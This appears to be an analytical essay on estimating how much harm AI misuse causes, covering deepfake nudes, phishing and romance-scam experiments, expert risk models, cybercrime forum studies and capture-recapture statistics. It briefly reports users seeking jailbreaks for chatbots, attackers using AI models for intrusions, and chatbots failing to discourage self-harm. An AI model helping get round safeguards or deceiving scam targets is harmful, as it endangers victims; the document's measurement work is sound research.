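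The net effect of a restriction is the number of images it stops in one place minus the number that people make elsewhere as a result. If a block stops 100,000 images, and 60% of the users switch to another tool and make half as many images there, they make 30,000 images elsewhere and the net reduction is 70,000.

When people switch from Grok to another app, the images they make may also do different harm. Grok posted its edits publicly, often under the woman's own photograph, whereas she may never see a picture made in a private app. Blocking new images also doesn't undo the harm from earlier ones. In late March, the institute could still find sexualised Grok images from December on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

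The effect of closing one AI tool is usually a lower limit on the effect of AI as a whole, because users can switch to other AI tools (displacement). If everyone blocked by Grok had switched to another AI tool and made just as many images, the closure would not have changed the total number of images. AI could still have been responsible for nearly all of them, because few of these people could have made them by hand.

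Displacement is rarely complete, however. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users have complained since late 2024 that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots are hard to find and usually stop working within a week. Some users moved to models they could run offline, which were slower and much less capable. The researchers conclude that safeguards discourage large-scale misuse by novices even when a determined person can get past them.

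### Experiments with AI-written messages

An experiment removes most of these problems, because the researcher decides at random who gets a message from AI and who gets one from a person. In a 2024 study, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked on the link. Of the people who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that AI had researched and written for each recipient, also 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

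The same results give very different values of R depending on the comparison. AI emails were clicked 4.5 times as often as generic emails (the match with the cryptocurrency figure is a coincidence), but only as often as those written by human experts. The right comparison depends on what the offender would have done without AI. A spammer who could not have researched each target without AI gains a great deal, while a skilled fraudster mainly saves time. If the fraudster uses that time to reach more targets, harm still rises, but the click rate doesn't show it. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts.

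Romance scams depend on long conversations, so a single email can't test them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, describes a blinded study in which people exchanged messages for a week with a human operator or an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The AI's compliance rate was 2.6 times as high, so 61% of the compliance would be attributable to AI if the alternative was a human operator as skilled as those in the study.

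Applying this ratio to money lost is a large leap. Doing a small favour for someone after a week is very different from sending them your savings after three months, and professional scammers may be better than the study's operators. The ratio also covers only one step. If AI gets 2.6 times as many people to the point of trusting a stranger but their banks stop most of the extra payments, R will be much lower. Hughes and colleagues object more broadly to laboratory work on criminal uses of AI, because criminals may lack the skill or the incentive to do what well-funded researchers can. This objection applies more to complex hacking than to chatting, which needs little equipment.

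### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can ask specialists to estimate R piece by piece. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine types of cyberattack. It calculates yearly harm as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Because the method estimates the number of attackers, it can include people who would not have attacked anyone without AI.

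The researchers first estimated each factor's value when attackers use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and an expert's review. They then asked how each value would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one type of attack, they used the Delphi method, in which nine experts answered, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models answer as if they were experts, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

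The estimate for each factor comes with a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

Multiplying the factors turns small disagreements into large ones. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 10%, and another thinks it raises each by 40%. The first expert's R is 1.1⁴, or about 1.5, and the second's is 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. The attributable fraction is then 32% for the first expert and 74% for the second. The real experts disagreed most about the factors that have no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the tasks. The language models often gave much lower estimates than the humans on these factors.

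The models estimated more risk with the AI of the time than without it for seven of the nine types of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. That seems right, especially since AI systems have improved a great deal since 2025. The method is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If two experts differ only on how many new attackers AI creates, police data on first-time offenders would help more than another benchmark.

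Expert estimates are also not fully independent of reports by AI companies and security firms, because specialists learn about criminals' use of AI partly from those reports. Agreement between an expert panel and the reports is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

### Speed, scale and depth in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, which is the same idea as R. Anthropic's investigators assess uplift by how AI changed an attack's speed, scale and depth.

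The report's example of speed is an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Its example of scale is a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. Its example of depth is a Russian-speaking espionage group that spent several days using stolen files to work out the design of a drone's vision system, including its parts and suppliers.

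The report has no control group of similar attackers working without AI, so the investigators rely on their judgment that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. They know the field well, so their judgment deserves some weight, but it doesn't give a value for R. For the Android apps, the criminal found the passwords with TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning program that doesn't need a language model. The criminal could therefore have reached some of the 1.8 million without AI.

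AI can also speed up an attack without increasing the harm. An intruder who needs three hours instead of three days may steal the same files. Speed increases harm only if defenders would have noticed a slower attack or if the intruder uses the time saved to steal from someone else.

Anthropic could get closer to a comparison by using its own bans, since each one cuts an attacker off from Claude on a known date. If the victims' security firms shared their records, investigators could check whether the attacks slowed over the next few weeks and how soon they returned to their earlier pace. Attackers who switched to another company's model would make the effect look smaller, just as Grok's app did for the restrictions on X. Some attackers might also stop because the ban frightened them, which would make the effect look larger.

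### Modest adoption on cybercrime forums

Evidence from forums where offenders trade advice is less dramatic. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 threads from a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. The threads contained AI-related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers read about 3,200 of them closely and later extended the study to July 2026.

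The study found little sign that AI had turned novices into capable hackers. Beginners already had ready-made scripts, which worked better for them than AI-written code they couldn't fix. Experienced programmers used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. AI mattered more in work that was already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, filling websites with text to earn advertising money, and some romance scams. One offender described answering people with a cloned voice in real time and, in a few cases, making live deepfake video calls. From January 2026, many more forum users adopted Claude for programming, but they used it mostly for general code and often complained that they couldn't make money from the finished product.

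Some posts suggest that AI can reduce a scammer's income. Romance scammers complained that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead, and that constant exposure to generated content has made targets more suspicious. If they are right, R could be above 1 for a scammer who adopts AI while total losses to this type of scam grow much less, or shrink.

Forum posts are poor evidence of the size of any effect, because people misjudge how much a tool helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to make them faster but took 19% longer with it. Offenders with a profitable method also have good reason not to post about it.

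The main objection to the forum study is that it covers only forums anyone can join. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations, but they argue that if AI had transformed crime elsewhere, guides and tools would have started to appear on the forums too. This argument is reasonable for hacking, where techniques tend to spread from skilled groups to amateurs. It is much weaker for scams, because a market in face-swap software appeared on Telegram and on marketplaces such as Huione Guarantee instead.

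This gap matters because a few large groups may do most of the harm. Suppose 95% of offenders are small operators who cause 10% of losses and have an R of 1.05, while the other 5% are organised groups who cause 90% of losses and have an R of 1.5. For the typical offender on a forum, AI accounts for about 5% of the harm. For all losses together it accounts for about 30%:

10% × 4.8% + 90% × 33.3% = 30.5%

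The forum study could therefore be right about most offenders, and Anthropic about a few dangerous ones, but neither gives the share of total harm that AI caused.

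## Combining sources and stating the uncertainty

No single source covers misuse all the way from the purchase of a tool to the harm that AI caused. An estimate usually has to take each term from a different record, and these records differ in what they count and how they tend to be wrong.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Likely error | Delay | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
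| Service revenue | Payments for a tool | Visitors to the listed sites | Misses free use; overstates abuse for dual-use apps | Weeks | Anyone can redo the sum; only sellers and payment firms know true sales |
| Blockchain links | Transfers between labelled addresses | Addresses found so far | Totals too low; AI's effect probably too high | Minutes for transfers, years for labels | Anyone for transfers; only the tracing firm for most labels |
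| Subscription and API bills | Paying accounts and tokens | All paying accounts | Either way: people share accounts or open many | Up to a month | The AI company or its auditor |
| Bank and platform records | Money lost | All transactions or plays on the service | Losses accurate; AI's part usually too low | Days to months | The bank or platform, and regulators |
| Vendor logs | Flagged conversations, banned accounts | All use of that service | Too high from false alarms, too low from missed cases | Months | The AI company |
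| Surveys | People who report an experience | The population sampled | Too low for images victims never see; too high from false answers | One to two years | Anyone, if the questions and data are public |
| Complaints | Reports to an authority | None for all victims | Too low; the AI label can err either way | Months to a year | The authority |
| Incident databases | Published cases | None | Too low, and tilted towards newsworthy cases | Days to years | Anyone, case by case |

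Averaging figures from different rows makes no sense, because the average of a number of accounts and a number of victims isn't a count of anything. It is better to use each source for the term it measures best, such as bank records for the loss per case and surveys for the number of people affected.

Researchers can sometimes get the denominator they need for a rate by studying a group whose members they can list. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) audited all 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of EU countries and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. These rates don't apply to the general public, since politicians are unusually visible. They also leave out pictures kept on private devices.

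### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many cases are on neither. Suppose the police have a list of 400 victims of deepfake blackmail, a charity has a list of 250, and 50 people are on both. The police know about 50 of the charity's 250 cases, or 20%. If they also know about 20% of all cases, the total is:

400 × 250 / 50 = 2,000

The lists contain 600 different people, so the other 1,400 are on neither. Researchers first used this formula to count fish in closed reservoirs (Binette and Steorts, 2021, *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*). The paper examines the formula's use for counting victims of modern slavery.

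The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. Incident databases don't meet this condition because they draw on the same news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, both rely mainly on news and trade media. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources too.

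Suppose there are 2,000 cases, of which 200 make national news. Two databases each record 160 of those 200. One also records 240 of the 1,800 obscure cases, and the other records 90. The databases again have 400 and 250 cases, but they now share about 128 famous cases and 12 obscure ones. The estimate is 400 × 250 / 140, or 714, just over a third of the true number. Binette and Steorts show that with two lists, differences in the cases' visibility lower the estimate in this way.

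Other problems push the estimate up. A victim whose bank has refunded the money may not tell the police, so the bank's list and the police list would share too few cases. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If software recognised only 25 of the 50 people on both the police and charity lists, the estimate would double to 4,000. The OECD's monitor is prone to missed matches because it groups articles within a four-day window, so one event can become several entries if newspapers return to it later.

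Some cases have no chance of appearing on either list. If another 10,000 people never learn that someone made a fake nude of them, neither the police nor the charity will hear from them, and the estimate stays at 2,000. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) states the formal requirement that every kind of case must have some chance of appearing on both lists. A scam that only a small Vietnamese newspaper covered may barely meet this requirement for incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

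Using more lists helps, but the estimate always depends on some assumption about the unseen cases that the data can't test. In Britain, police, charities and other bodies had listed 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery. One statistical program estimated the total at 10,000 to 15,000. When Binette and Steorts made one of its settings very slightly stricter, the range widened to 10,000 to 30,000.

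A more honest approach is to state how strongly the lists might depend on each other and report the resulting range. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, do this with an odds ratio (OR), which is how many times higher the odds of being on one list are for cases on the other. For two lists:

unseen cases = OR × (cases only on list 1 × cases only on list 2) / cases on both

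In the news example, 260 cases are only on the first list, 110 are only on the second and 140 are on both. The number of cases on neither list is therefore about 204 (260 × 110 / 140) times the odds ratio. If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the total is 714. If the odds ratio is 10, the total is about 2,550. The true total of 2,000 corresponds to an odds ratio of 7.3. An analyst who knew that both databases relied on the news could reasonably have reported a range of 700 to 2,600.

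### Floors and ceilings

The same approach works when there is only one list. The analyst gives a floor, a ceiling and the assumption that determines where the truth lies between them. For example, Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, of which $893 million was in complaints that mentioned AI. If those complaints were right and no other offender used AI, the reported losses from crimes involving AI were $0.9 billion. If every offender used it, they were $20.9 billion. In general:

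losses from crimes involving AI = $0.9 billion + q × $20.0 billion

Here q is the share of the remaining losses in which the offender used AI but the complaint didn't mention it. If q is 10%, the total is $2.9 billion, and if it is 50%, the total is $10.9 billion. This range is too wide for a headline figure, but it shows that q is worth investigating. Detectives could examine a few hundred randomly chosen complaints that don't mention AI, which would narrow the range far more than another year of the same statistics. The total would still include losses that would have happened without AI, so it has to be multiplied by the attributable fraction to get attributable harm.

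The $893 million is a slightly unreliable lower bound because it includes complaints about fake "AI trading robots".

### From nudify revenue to people depicted

For fake sexual images, an analyst can start from the revenue of the 18 websites in Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The calculation has three inputs:

people depicted = revenue ÷ price per image ÷ images per person

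The revenue range below is twice the six-month estimate. The prices come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and the range for images per person is a guess. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a year | $5.2 million | $13.8 million | $36.8 million | 14% |
| Price per image | $0.10 | $0.22 | $0.50 | 9% |
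| Images per person | 2 | 20 | 200 | 77% |

The middle values give about 62 million images of 3.1 million people. Choosing the most extreme value of every input gives a range of 52,000 to 184 million people, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Mengesha and colleagues describe each input by an uncertainty factor, the number by which one multiplies or divides the middle value to reach the ends of a 95% range. The factors here are about 2.7 for revenue, 2.2 for price and 10 for images per person. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is:

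exp(√((ln 2.7)² + (ln 2.2)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 14

The range is then 220,000 to 43 million people. The last column of the table shows how much each input contributes to the sum under the square root.

Better revenue data would hardly narrow the range. Even if the sites published audited accounts showing their exact revenue, the range would still be 270,000 to 35 million. Knowing that the average number of images per person was within a factor of 1.5 of 20 would narrow it to between 820,000 and 12 million.

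That average is hard to guess because a few users can dominate it. In a lawsuit against xAI and another AI company, the law firm Lieff Cabraser alleges that a man used a photograph of his 11-year-old stepdaughter to generate roughly 7,000 sexually explicit images. Even a service's own files may not be enough to work out the average. More than a million images leaked from the AI image generator MagicEdit, but the number of real people affected is unclear, according to BeyondMachines' *AI image generator MagicEdit leaks over 1 million explicit images*. An investigator with a seized server could make a rough estimate, without identifying anyone, by counting the different photographs each customer had uploaded.

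A survey avoids the problem by counting people directly. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on research led by RMIT University, which surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of these, 7% said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18. The three countries have about 340 million adults, so 7% is about 24 million people. If these people were spread evenly over three years and nobody was counted twice, that would be 8 million a year.

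The survey result is within the range estimated from revenue, but that range is very wide. Any result between 0.2% and 38% would have fitted, even if everyone the sites' customers depicted lived in those three countries. The survey also covers free tools, images made on home computers, and threats to release an image, which the websites' revenue doesn't measure.

In the survey, men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2% against 3.8%), whereas Shultz found far more women than men among the politicians depicted. Both findings could be right, since Shultz searched for public pornography and the survey includes private blackmail. But some respondents may have clicked "yes" carelessly.

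Offenders' answers provide a partial check on the 7% figure. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of 7,231 adults in the same three countries admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such images. To account for the 7%, offenders would need to have targeted an average of about 2.2 adults each, which is plausible. But both results probably come from the same survey, and a careless respondent could have claimed to be both victim and offender. The researchers could check how many people did.

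Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The revenue calculation spans a factor of almost 200, so by that standard it shouldn't be published as a count of victims. UNICEF Innocenti's survey figure of 1.1 million children in nine countries makes about a million people a year a reasonable minimum worldwide. The true number is probably several million, but there is no reliable upper limit.

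### What has to stay constant in a trend

An estimate can be far too low and still show the right trend, as long as it is too low by the same proportion every year. That requires using the same detector, case definition and coverage each year.

When an AI company replaces its detector, it can run both versions on the same saved sample to estimate how much of a change in flags comes from the new detector. Suppose flags rise from 1,000 to 1,800 per 10 million conversations after the change. On a sample from before the change, the old detector flags 1,000 per 10 million and the new one flags 1,500. The new detector accounts for a 50% rise, so flagged activity grew by 20% (1,800 ÷ 1,500). This assumes the new detector's error rates have stayed the same since the sample was taken.

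Survey definitions change too. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2% of respondents in ten countries reported being victims and 1.8% reported being offenders. The later figures of 7% and 3.2% are not directly comparable, because they come from three countries and the two surveys asked different questions. Repeating the old questions in the same countries would show how much of the rise is real.

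A change in coverage can be mistaken for a rise or fall in misuse. San Francisco sued nudify websites that had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, about 33 million a month. That is roughly three times the October 2025 figure for the ten leading sites in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, but the gap isn't evidence of a decline because the two counts covered different sets of sites.

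Incident counts have a similar weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from one research site. If that site closed, the count would fall even if agents failed as often as before.

Reports of a trend in harm should also show the trend in use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when Americans sought support, which is harm to users rather than misuse. They estimated that this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the total number of support conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by two thirds, but their share of support conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate applies OpenAI's published percentages to every chatbot, so the direction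 of the trend is more credible than the totals.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for the same problem and found 2 cases in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that described a general pattern instead of a single event. They could not determine a trend for deepfake scams because scammers don't report how many people they try to deceive.

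### Records worth linking

The most useful new data would connect known losses to known uses of AI. A bank could take 1,000 confirmed romance scams and give an AI company the phone numbers and email addresses that the scammers had used. Suppose 300 of the scams match an account. The company would then have to review how the matched accounts were used, because more than a billion people use AI and many scammers would have an account anyway. If accounts linked to 120 of the scams had been used to write messages to victims, at least 12% of the 1,000 scams involved that company's AI. The share involving any AI could be much higher, since some scammers use other contact details, other companies' models or models on their own computers. The bank could then compare losses in the 120 cases with losses in similar scams to help estimate the attributable fraction.

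The text of scam messages may be better for matching scams to AI usage logs than names or bank accounts, since the account that receives the money often belongs to someone other than the scammer. Many victims still have the conversation on their phones, and an AI company could search its logs for the same sentences. A long exact match would be strong evidence that its model had handled the text. The search would miss messages that the scammer had reworded or translated elsewhere.

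Privacy law allows some of this but not a free exchange of customer files. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but companies may use only what they need, and the regulation tightly restricts private records of criminal offences. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering, but an ordinary AI company can't join because it isn't a financial institution. American banks also may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so they would have to match the underlying fraud cases instead. Police can demand records from both banks and AI companies, but they do so for particular investigations, so the records aren't a random sample.

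The two companies can count matching customers without seeing each other's customer lists. With a technique called private set intersection, both scramble their identifiers with secret keys and learn only how many match. Reviewing the matched accounts requires more access, which the companies could give to an independent body, such as a national statistics office, under a confidentiality agreement. That body would publish only a short table of counts, leaving out any so small that they might identify someone.

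Trade secret law lets an AI company keep its logs private but doesn't stop it from publishing a count based on them. Contracts with business customers may rule out some uses of their data. Where they don't, the company has to be willing to publish the count, or a regulator has to require it.

### A checklist for published figures

- Does the figure measure spending, use, harm, or harm that would not have happened without AI?
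- Is the unit a person, an account, a message or an image, and over what period?
- If it is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
- Who decided that AI was involved, and what could they see?
- How many real cases does the method miss, and how many of its positive results are wrong?
- How much of the total comes from one case, one company or one survey answer?
- Which input is a guess, and what happens to the result if that guess is ten times too high or too low?
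- If the figure shows a rise, did the detector, the definition or the coverage change?
- If it shows that AI made crime worse, what would the same offenders have done without it?
- Could anyone who doesn't benefit from the answer repeat the calculation?
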